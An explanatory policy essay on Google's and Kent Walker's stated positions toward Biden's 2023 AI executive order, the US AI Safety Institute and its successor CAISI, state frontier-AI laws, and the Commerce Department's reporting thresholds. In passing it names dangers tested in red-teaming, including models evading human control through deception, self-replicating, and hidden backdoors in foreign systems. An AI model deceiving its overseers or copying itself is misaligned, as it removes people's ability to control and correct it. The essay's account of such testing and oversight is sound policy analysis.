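# Kent Walker and Google on the Biden AI executive order and the US AI Safety Institute

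## What the 2023 order required and who speaks for Google

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. It set the first US federal reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models and assigned a large programme of safety work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and has no power to regulate. NIST placed much of that work in a new US AI Safety Institute. Google develops the kind of models the order targeted, and Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, has been the company's main public spokesman on the subject. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but the institute still exists under another name.

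### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, written for the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power the president already has, either from Article II of the Constitution or from a statute in which Congress delegated it. Biden based the reporting requirement for AI developers on the Defense Production Act. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (White House, 2023), he described the act as a law for the most urgent moments, such as wartime mobilisation or the development of COVID vaccines.

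A president cannot use an executive order to spend more than Congress has appropriated, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) notes. Orders remain in force when a president leaves, but a successor can cancel one by signing another, for any reason and without consulting Congress, unless Congress has written the old order into statute. Richards gives the example of a rule about notices telling federal contractors' employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush introduced it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

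Biden knew of this weakness and told the audience at the signing that "we still need Congress to act." Fifteen months later, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order. It lists 78 presidential actions for revocation and gives Order 14110 a single line, between entries on vaccination rules for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank.

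Revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies have already done under it. Three days after revoking the 2023 order, Trump signed a second order telling his advisers to review those actions and identify any that conflicted with the new policy. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review could not yet tell which actions would stop (*The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025).

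### The promises of July 2023

The order built on voluntary commitments that seven companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Walker attended for Google, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Seven Tech Companies at White House Commit to Prevent AI Risks*, which incorrectly gives his title as "President of Google".

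The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. In the first and most demanding, the companies promised to "red-team" their models, meaning to attack them deliberately in search of flaws, using both their own staff and outside experts. They would test whether a model could hack, copy itself, or help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it does). They would reward outsiders who found weaknesses, mark AI-generated audio and images to show their origin, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of each major new model. The last two commitments, to research societal risks and to develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate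 change, are so loose that it is hard to see how a company could break them.

Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than any released at the time, and the text lists Google's PaLM 2 among the models that set that bar. Those commitments therefore applied to Google's next model but not to PaLM 2, which it was already selling. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the text sets no other end date and no penalty for a breach. The White House called the promises a first step towards binding obligations. The campaign group Accountable Tech also welcomed them as a first step, but its *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023) warned that they were no substitute for executive and legislative action.

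### The parts of the order that reached Google

Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, write that the order directs over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions. These cover eight policy areas, including safety and security, worker support, privacy and international leadership. Nearly all of the order instructs agencies, so only a few parts would have affected a company like Google.

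The most direct was section 4.2. It required companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them, to report to the federal government on those models, with a threshold of computing power to settle which ones counted for the time being. The term is the order's own, and the full text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines it in section 3(k). A dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

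- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from raw data without people labelling each example;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters (the weights again, roughly);
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

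The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model still counts if it has safeguards meant to keep users away from the dangerous capability. A company like Google, which builds safeguards into the models it offers to the public, could not have used them to take a model out of the definition.

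Section 4.2 required companies to disclose information, including test results, but gave no official the power to block a release. Biden overstated the requirement at the signing when he said companies would have to prove their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them.

Section 4.1, on testing, gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for developers on red-teaming, above all for dual-use foundation models, and to start work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities that could cause harm. NIST also had to write a supplement on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations released in January 2023. None of this bound Google directly. But under the reporting duty, developers would have to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, so anyone who influenced the guidance would also influence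 what the government saw.

Section 4.6 of the order covered models whose weights anyone can download. Publishing weights helps outside researchers and smaller firms, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards. The section required the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits, and on possible voluntary, regulatory and international responses, and then report to the president with recommendations. It placed no restrictions on the models themselves.

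Section 10 covered the government's own use of AI, which matters to Google as a supplier. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies run, had to set minimum risk-management practices for uses affecting people's rights or safety and recommend how agencies should independently check vendors' claims. The section also favored companies that sell chatbots. It discouraged agencies from blanket bans on generative AI and told officials to prioritize chat and coding tools in the security approval that federal cloud products need.

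Google's cloud business also had a stake in the order, because another part of section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to propose rules making US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The order's statement of principles referred to dominant firms using chips, computing power, cloud storage and data to disadvantage competitors, without naming any company.

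### The AI Safety Institute and its second life

The order gave the testing work to NIST, and the government created the institute to carry it out. The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom, two days after Biden signed the order. NIST (2023) described the institute and an attached consortium of outside organisations as central to its response to the order.

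The institute had the same powers as its parent, NIST. It could develop tests, write guidance, build test environments with other agencies and compare methods with partner countries. It could also examine a company's model if the company agreed, but it could not demand access, fine anybody or block a release. NIST said it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry", and it asked consortium members to contribute expertise, models, data, infrastructure or space for visiting researchers. Google's cooperation with the institute was therefore always voluntary, which is part of what makes it informative.

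Because the institute rested on a decision of the Commerce Department, it outlasted the order. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the new remit. CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems for hidden backdoors and malign influence, and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

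The tone changed more than the function. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and CAISI is also to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, whereas the old institute was to share best practices with allies. But CAISI stayed inside NIST, kept testing models, and still needed a developer's consent. It had no basis in statute. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would require NIST to have a centre of this kind, renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Under the bill, a commerce secretary could not eliminate the centre just by announcing a reorganisation.

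### Kent Walker, and what counts as Google's position

Walker joined Google in 2006 and is President of Global Affairs at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google's *Kent Walker* describes him as in charge of the company's engagement with governments worldwide. A 2026 conference biography, GASA's *Kent Walker*, lists his teams as content policy, government and regulatory affairs, and legal, risk and compliance. TechNet's *Kent Walker*, which seems to be older, adds the title of chief legal officer. Both credit him with overseeing the creation of Google's AI Principles in 2018 and then chairing an internal review council, though they name the council differently.

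So Walker is the company's senior advocate and has long had a role in its internal rules on AI. That role may be growing. In August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, into the global affairs organisation. Some inside the company worried that working closer to the lobbyists would make the team less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models.

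Walker's blog posts and speeches are the clearest evidence of what Google wants the public and politicians to think its position is. They are authoritative because speaking for Google on policy is his job, but they are also general, and supporting "responsible regulation" in a blog post commits a company to very little. Google's filings with federal agencies are usually more revealing, because an agency asks about a definition, a deadline or a draft rule, and the company has to say which words it would change. A trade association's filing is weaker evidence, even when Google is a member, because the association speaks for many firms and any of them may have disagreed with a given line.

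MeriTalk reported that in 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release. Signing such an agreement is better evidence than any speech that Google will accept government testing on those terms. It does not prove that Google would accept the same testing as a legal requirement, since a company might well sign a voluntary agreement in the hope of avoiding a compulsory one.

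### Timeline, July 2023 to June 2026

- 21 July 2023: Google and six other companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1 November 2023: The Commerce Department announces the US AI Safety Institute.
- June 2024: Walker publishes seven principles for AI regulation and endorses five bills in Congress on Google's behalf.
- August 2024: The institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
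- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order.
- 23 January 2025: Trump orders a review of everything agencies did under it.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick announces that the institute will become CAISI.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- 2026: CAISI announces its testing agreement with Google DeepMind.
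- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with advanced models before other trusted partners get them. The review is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it could leave gaps if major developers decline.
- June 2026: Google proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee.

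## Google's stated position, from the signing to the revocation and after

Walker responded to the order in a post on X the day Biden signed it. He wrote that AI should benefit everyone in America, that Google was reviewing the order, and that the company was confident its "long-standing AI responsibility practices will align with its principles". He added that Google would keep working with others to maximise AI's potential for good.

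The White House (2023) reprinted the post the next day on a page of reactions from people whom its introduction described as having "applauded" the order, though Walker had not quite done that. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the order "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology" and linked it to the July commitments and to parallel work by the G7 countries. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, called it the gold standard for how governments should regulate AI at that stage. Even the US Chamber of Commerce picked out things it liked, such as faster work on standards. Walker did not endorse anything specific, including the reporting duty, NIST's work on testing, or Biden's call for Congress to act. If Google's practices already matched the order's principles, the order gave Google no reason to change them.

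The post is too short to support much interpretation. Walker was then Alphabet's chief legal officer as well as its head of global affairs, and a lawyer who had had a long document for only a few hours had good reason to say he was still reading it. Smith's warmer statement did not mention the reporting duty either. Security Boulevard (2023) carried another comment in which Walker, speaking partly as a supplier, looked forward to "engaging constructively with government agencies", including on making government services better, faster and more secure.

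### Google's filings while the order stood

Google soon had formal opportunities to be more specific about the order. In December 2023 NIST asked the public for help with its assignments under sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11, which dealt with testing, AI-generated content and international standards. Respondents could choose their topics, according to NIST's notice in the Federal Register (2023). Google filed its response on 2 February 2024, the same day as Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to NIST's published list of comments. In May, NIST explained in the Federal Register (2024) that it had drawn on the comments for three draft documents, which covered synthetic content, the risks of generative AI and a plan for global standards. NIST had received more than 200 comments, so Google's participation is weak evidence of how much it shaped the drafts.

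Google's next filing was on open models, for a consultation on downloadable weights that section 4.6 of the order required. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, ran the consultation. Google had an interest on both sides because it sold access to its closed Gemini models and had released Gemma, a family of small models with downloadable weights, in February 2024.

Google's *National Telecommunications and Information Administration Response to Request for Comment* (2024), dated 27 March, begins by rejecting a simple split between open and closed models and describes a range of options instead. A developer can keep a model entirely to itself, or let customers use it through an API, a controlled connection to a model on the developer's servers. It can also share the weights with vetted researchers, let anyone download them under a licence, or publish the code and other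 components as well.

Google argued that risk rises along this range mainly because a developer cannot take back published weights, even if users later discover a dangerous ability. Other people can retrain the model for malicious purposes. Flaws also spread into modified versions, whereas a company that runs a model behind an API can fix them in one place.

Google concluded from this that developers of frontier models would have to meet "a very high safety threshold" before releasing the weights. For some future models, it favoured a strong presumption against releasing the weights at all. It suggested that a developer could first offer its most capable model through an API for an extended period, and consider publishing the weights only if no major safety incident occurred. But Google thought the benefits of many existing open models still outweighed the risks, and it urged the Commerce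 Department to be cautious about restricting releases before there were precise definitions.

Google accepted the order's premise that some general-purpose models could be dangerous enough to need special treatment, and cited the order's category of dual-use foundation models in support. It wrote that labs should not decide alone where the limits lay, and wanted governments and civil society to help. It named the AI Safety Institute among the bodies that could advance this work.

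This position suited Google commercially. Customers used its best models through its own servers, so a presumption against openly releasing frontier models would have restricted Google less than a competitor like Meta, which published the weights of its Llama 2 model. That does not make the argument wrong, and Google had applied some of it to itself. It held Gemma to a stricter standard than its closed models because it would have fewer ways to limit misuse after release. Its testers also retrained the Gemma models to behave badly, to find the most harm the models could do.

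Walker was more upbeat in public. At a 2024 event, he said efforts to agree on how to govern AI were going "surprisingly well" and cited Biden's order and NIST's risk framework as signs of progress, according to The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’*. He wanted rules that would enable the industry, especially given Chinese investment in large language models, and warned against a fragmented system of state laws. He also opposed a dedicated AI regulator, saying the country needed "every agency to be an AI agency".

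### The seven principles of June 2024

Google's clearest praise for the order came on 26 June 2024, when Walker (2024) devoted a section of *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* to arguing that the US government's approach was working. He wrote that the order had "provided detailed guidance for regulators", but did not mention what it required of developers. He said Google had welcomed the order, the voluntary commitments and Congress's work on AI because Washington was weighing benefits as well as risks, working to widen access to AI tools and training, and bringing government and industry together. He also endorsed five bills from the AI roadmap of a bipartisan Senate group.

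His principles were to support responsible innovation, focus on outputs, strike a balance on copyright, plug gaps in existing laws, empower existing agencies, adopt a "hub-and-spoke" model, and align rules across jurisdictions. Several relate directly to the order.

AI rules can address a system's outputs (what it produces or does, such as an unfair loan decision or a defamatory article) or its inputs (how a developer builds it, including the data, methods and computing power). Walker argued that regulators should not try to manage fast-changing computer science, and that rules aimed at specific outputs would deal with real problems without blocking useful work. This is sensible for most uses of AI. A banking regulator, for example, can judge whether a lender treated an applicant unfairly without knowing how developers trained the model.

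The argument for regulating outputs rather than inputs is less convincing for the dangers behind section 4.2 of the order. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator who waits for the harmful output acts too late. The reporting duty used a threshold of computing power and applied while a company was still developing a model, so by Walker's own distinction it largely regulated inputs. He did not say how he reconciled this with his praise for the order.

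Two of the other principles followed from his view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the engine. He wrote that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it, so lawmakers should look for gaps in existing law instead of duplicating it. He also argued that since the United States has no "Department of Engines", it should not expect one set of AI rules to fit every industry.

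But an agency that oversees banks or medicines may know little about AI. Walker's answer was a hub-and-spoke model. The hub would be a centre of technical knowledge at an agency like NIST, and the spokes would be the existing regulators, which would keep their powers and draw on the hub's advice. Walker had made the same proposal in an earlier interview with Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank. Duffy's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* records him calling for a central organisation to develop "expertise and state capacity" while regulators in each sector assessed the effects of AI there.

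The order roughly followed the hub-and-spoke model, with NIST writing technical guidance and other agencies dealing with AI in their own fields, so Google could easily support it. But NIST cannot regulate, and a frontier model that nobody has yet put to a particular use belongs to no sector, so no agency would have clear authority over the company that trained it. The order partly filled this gap with its reporting requirement. Google's June 2026 proposal for a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO) is another way to fill it.

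Walker cited more than 600 AI bills in the states and called for "truly national approaches", but he did not ask Congress to override state law.

### The revocation and the arguments over it

Trump gave his reasons in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which also began the review of what agencies had done. He treated existing AI policies as obstacles to American innovation, called for AI systems free of ideological bias, and set the goal of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI. But Biden's order put few obstacles directly in a developer's way, and its main demand on a company like Google was for information. Trump's argument is stronger when applied to what agencies might later have done under the order, since guidelines and reporting duties can grow into requirements.

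When Biden signed the order, Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office earlier in his term, said in a statement on the White House's page of reactions that it offered the guidance needed to ensure safe and effective AI. She commended the administration for acting quickly and within its authority on potential harms, above all to vulnerable and marginalised communities. Trump was concerned instead with delays for the people who build AI. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much guidance and reporting slow developers down, which neither Nelson's statement nor Trump's order measured.

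Google continued to use NIST's work after the revocation. Its February 2025 *Responsible AI Progress Report* described the company's methods for managing AI risks as "aligned to the NIST framework". That framework predated Biden's order, so Google's continued use of it does not reveal the company's view of the revocation.

### The filing of March 2025

The new administration then asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Google welcomed Trump's goal of American dominance in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March. "For too long," it wrote, AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the harm misguided regulation could do to innovation, competitiveness and scientific leadership. It added that this was beginning to change under the new administration.

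Most of the filing covers what government could do to help the industry grow. Google put energy first and called a possible shortage of new supply the main near-term limit on building AI infrastructure. It cited a projection that demand from AI data centres would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It also asked for research funding, easier government purchasing of AI and cloud services, and copyright rules that would let developers train on publicly available material.

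Google named neither Biden's order nor the AI Safety Institute, and it did not comment on the revocation. A company that sells to the federal government has reasons to keep quiet about a new president's decisions whatever it thinks of them, so this silence is not evidence of approval or regret. Google did, however, openly criticize the Biden administration's AI export rules, complaining that they put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers.

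It also recommended keeping the Biden-era guidelines on AI in national security, including restrictions on use and minimum practices for managing risk, and encouraged NIST to continue its "critical frontier security work", including voluntary evaluations of models. The AI Safety Institute did this work within NIST, and its future was uncertain until Lutnick's announcement that June. Google was in effect asking the administration to keep the institute's functions, without using a name associated with Biden.

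Google left the complaint about risks out of a shorter version for its public blog, but kept a line from a speech by Vice President JD Vance about the chance to "catch lightning in a bottle".

Google's most consequential request was for the administration to support pre-empting state laws that affect frontier models. It argued that such models are a federal matter and that a patchwork of state rules would slow development. This went further than Walker had in 2024, because Congress can set a national standard and still let states add to it, which pre-emption prevents. Biden's order had been revoked and no federal statute set safety rules for frontier models, so overriding state laws without passing one would have left developers with few binding duties specific to those models. Google did want a unified national framework focused on security, but the federal work it described consisted largely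 of voluntary evaluations, guidelines and industry standards.

### State laws and the paper of June 2026

California passed a law on frontier AI models in September 2025, and New York followed in December. Illinois came next, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. All three laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. The firm judged that, with federal legislation unlikely soon, the three states had in effect created a national standard.

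In June 2026 Google wrote in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* that it had "supported" state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. These frameworks set out levels of risk and what a developer will do if a model reaches them. Google did not name a state or a bill, or say when it had given its support. By contrast, Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill by number and praised its strength. Backing a bill while its opponents can still kill it takes more commitment than approving of it afterwards, and Google's statement does not show which it did.

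Google's support for state laws in 2026 looks like a reversal of its 2025 request to override them. Part of the explanation is that the laws turned out to be mild. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most pro-regulatory state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Google noted that most frontier labs already had frameworks, as its own DeepMind does. Google can easily support a law requiring it to publish a document it already publishes, especially if the law also requires this of less careful competitors.

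Google also still wanted national rules. In the same paper, it wrote that the federal government "should ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters important to national security. A company can support a state law as a stopgap and still want Congress to replace it. Google had complained in 2025 about a patchwork, and three states with similar requirements are less of a patchwork than 600 different bills.

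### Steady principles or changing administrations

A good deal of the record supports the reading that Google held a single position and changed only its emphasis. Under both presidents, Google wanted national rules, reliance on existing law and a technical role for NIST. In July 2026, on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier and Walker, 2026), Walker was still calling for "regulating outputs, not inputs". He had also described AI as a technology race in June 2024, while praising Biden's order, so the talk of global competition in the March 2025 filing was not new.

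The other reading is that Google told each administration what it wanted to hear. The best evidence is two statements made less than nine months apart. In June 2024 Walker wrote that Washington's approach was working, partly because it balanced risks and benefits. In March 2025 Google wrote that policymakers had paid too much attention to risks for too long. It credited the new administration with starting to correct this, which makes most sense if the old one had been part of the problem, though Google could say that it meant Europe or the states. In 2026 Google endorsed the early government access to advanced models that Trump's June order had asked for, so it has now spoken well of AI orders from both presidents.

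Each reading fits part of the record. Google's account of what was wrong with American AI policy changed with the government, and Google lost nothing by changing it. Its requests changed much less, and some did not suit the administration in office. It asked for NIST's frontier work to continue when Trump's officials had not yet settled the institute's future. It declared support for state safety laws when, as CSIS notes, the federal government's stated goal was a framework that could override the states.

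Google's requests did change in one important way, and the change of president does not explain it. In its March 2025 filing, in a passage on foreign rules, Google wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. Fifteen months later it proposed a federally overseen organisation that would verify a lab's safety practices before the lab launched a frontier model. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, presented this as a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation. Asked on the podcast why anyone should take the plan more seriously than Google's earlier ones, he said the tools were becoming more powerful, people needed to be able to trust them, and it was time to break the stalemate.

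Google was also responding to events in Washington. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, OpenAI had published its own plan for federal rules on 2 June, just after Trump's order on advanced AI and in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill in the House. A company that expects regulation has an interest in proposing rules it can accept. But Google was now asking for more oversight than it had in 2025, under the same president who had revoked Biden's order.

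## Mandatory reporting and the computing threshold

Section 4.2 was the part of Biden's order most likely to make Google disclose something it would have preferred to keep private. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), it required any company developing or intending to develop a dual-use foundation model (in short, a powerful general-purpose model with dangerous uses) to keep the federal government informed about:

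- its current and planned training, including how it protected that work from attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what it had done about the problems they revealed.

Until NIST published guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any tests they had already run on a few specific dangers, including helping non-state actors make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication.

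A separate duty covered computing clusters, the large groups of linked machines used to train models. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a big enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. Both duties were relevant to Google, which develops models and rents out computing power.

The order left the Commerce Department to decide which models and computing clusters were large enough to require reporting, and set interim thresholds until it did. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a detailed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the main thresholds but changed the description of a cluster.

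| | Order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same threshold, handled in a separate survey |
| Maximum speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| Network speed within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
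| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |

### The legal basis

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports and records, including to study whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

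BIS therefore had to explain how general-purpose AI models related to defence production. It argued that makers of military equipment already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies could build the most powerful models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for defence products. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

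At a House hearing, a member complained that Congress had never authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" The act's wording on industry studies seems broad enough to cover a survey of AI developers, and BIS had long surveyed other industries under it. Tests of whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a biological weapon have a weaker connection to defense production, because they have more to do with public safety than with what American industry can supply. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the reporting but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly.

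### From a single survey to quarterly reports

BIS first used the power on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at a Stanford event, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

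Under the existing rules, a company had to answer only when BIS sent it a survey, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explained in Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024). The September proposal would have made reporting automatic. It would have worked like this:

1. A company checks whether it has carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the threshold, or plans to do either within six months.
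2. If so, it notifies BIS by email on the next quarterly date: 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October.
3. BIS sends questions about training, weights, red-team results and other matters of safety or national security.
4. The company answers within 30 days. It has 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one, though it can ask for longer to clarify.
5. It keeps reporting each quarter until it has confirmed seven times in a row that it has nothing to report.

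A company had to notify BIS of any AI training run above 10^26 operations, whether or not it thought the model was dangerous. BIS would then ask about the dangers. Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2024) warned that a company that failed to notify BIS might face a demand for the information or criminal prosecution.

BIS accepted comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024, and Trump revoked the order a little over three months later. The proposal was still at the "Final Rule Stage" in the agency's spring 2025 agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of the Commerce Department's agenda, does not list it among pending, completed or withdrawn rules. The omission is weak evidence that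 BIS dropped the proposal, because the summary covers only rules affecting trade. There is no known final rule or formal withdrawal. Because BIS had cited Biden's order as part of its legal authority, it would at least have had to rewrite the proposal before adopting it.

### What the thresholds mean in practice

A cluster running at the threshold of 10^20 operations a second would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20, or one million, seconds (about 11.6 days) to reach the other main threshold, 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, the same cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second and takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

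A cluster would need about 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, to reach the cluster threshold of 10^20. The government needed both thresholds because a cluster one-fifth of that size would fall below this one but could still train a model past 10^26 operations in about 145 days at 40% utilisation.

A 29-day training run also fits between two quarterly notices. Suppose a company decides in late April to start one on 1 May. The 15 April notice date has passed, so the company can finish the run around 30 May and not have to notify BIS until 15 July. If BIS sends questions that day and the company takes the full 30 days to answer, BIS gets the answers in mid-August, when the company may already have released the model. The six-month forecast would usually prevent this, because companies tend to plan their largest training runs well ahead, but the forecast relies on the company's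 own account of its plans.

Google's early Gemini models were probably below the threshold. BIS wrote in September 2024 that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing work by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI has estimated that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, or half the threshold. Google did not publish the figure, so this outside estimate is based on limited evidence, and it does not cover later Gemini models. Google might still have had to report if it planned a larger model or had a large enough cluster.

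### Did Google report?

Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI and Google will be required to notify the government* (2024) named Google in its headline, but the remarks it quoted from Raimondo named no company. In October 2024 the administration announced that developers of the most powerful systems had reported their red-team results, training plans and large clusters to the Commerce Department. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) and the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) carry the announcement in almost the same words, and neither identifies the companies.

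BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with large resources. Google was probably among them, but neither Google nor the government is known to have confirmed that Google received or answered the survey. The government's silence may be due to the Defense Production Act, which generally prohibits officials from publishing what companies submit.

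Google also has no known public comment on the BIS proposal, so there is no direct evidence of what it thought of quarterly reporting, the 30-day deadline or the questions BIS planned to ask. It had, however, sent detailed views on open models to another part of the Commerce Department six months earlier.

### The associations and the Future of Life Institute

Two business groups did comment: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). Their views are not necessarily Google's, and neither filing attributes anything to a particular member.

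Neither CCIA nor the Chamber asked BIS to abandon the reporting. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) recommended reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. The Chamber wanted annual reports. Both argued that BIS had underestimated the work at 5,000 hours a year across all companies. They divided this by 15 companies to get 333 hours each, which the Chamber treated as a maximum. It is actually the lowest average the estimate allows, because the average rises if fewer companies report. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each.

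The burden is still a weak objection for a company the size of Google. Even ten times 333 hours is less than two full-time employees work in a year, and a company that can train a model with 10^26 operations can afford to hire them. Less frequent reports would also make the timing problem much worse. If notices were due only once a year, on 15 April, the company that started training on 1 May would not have to report until the following spring, unless BIS also asked for longer forecasts.

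The associations had a better argument about secrecy. A list of every large training run a company plans for the next six months would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, and BIS proposed to collect this information by email. CCIA asked for a more secure method and for limits on how much data the government gathered. Both associations wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. BIS had already promised to treat the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, but it had not explained how it would protect them from hackers.

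CCIA also asked for consistent guidance on counting operations. BIS had already specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which can double a developer's total. It had also defined training to include both the initial run and later fine-tuning. CCIA found this definition unclear and wanted a list of activities that companies would not have to report.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, thought that BIS was asking for too little. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, argued on its behalf that average test results can hide rare but dangerous ones, such as when a model that usually fails to help with a biological attack occasionally succeeds. He wanted companies to submit raw red-team data, including unusual results, with anonymous descriptions of the testers' expertise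 and conflicts of interest. He also wanted them to report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them.

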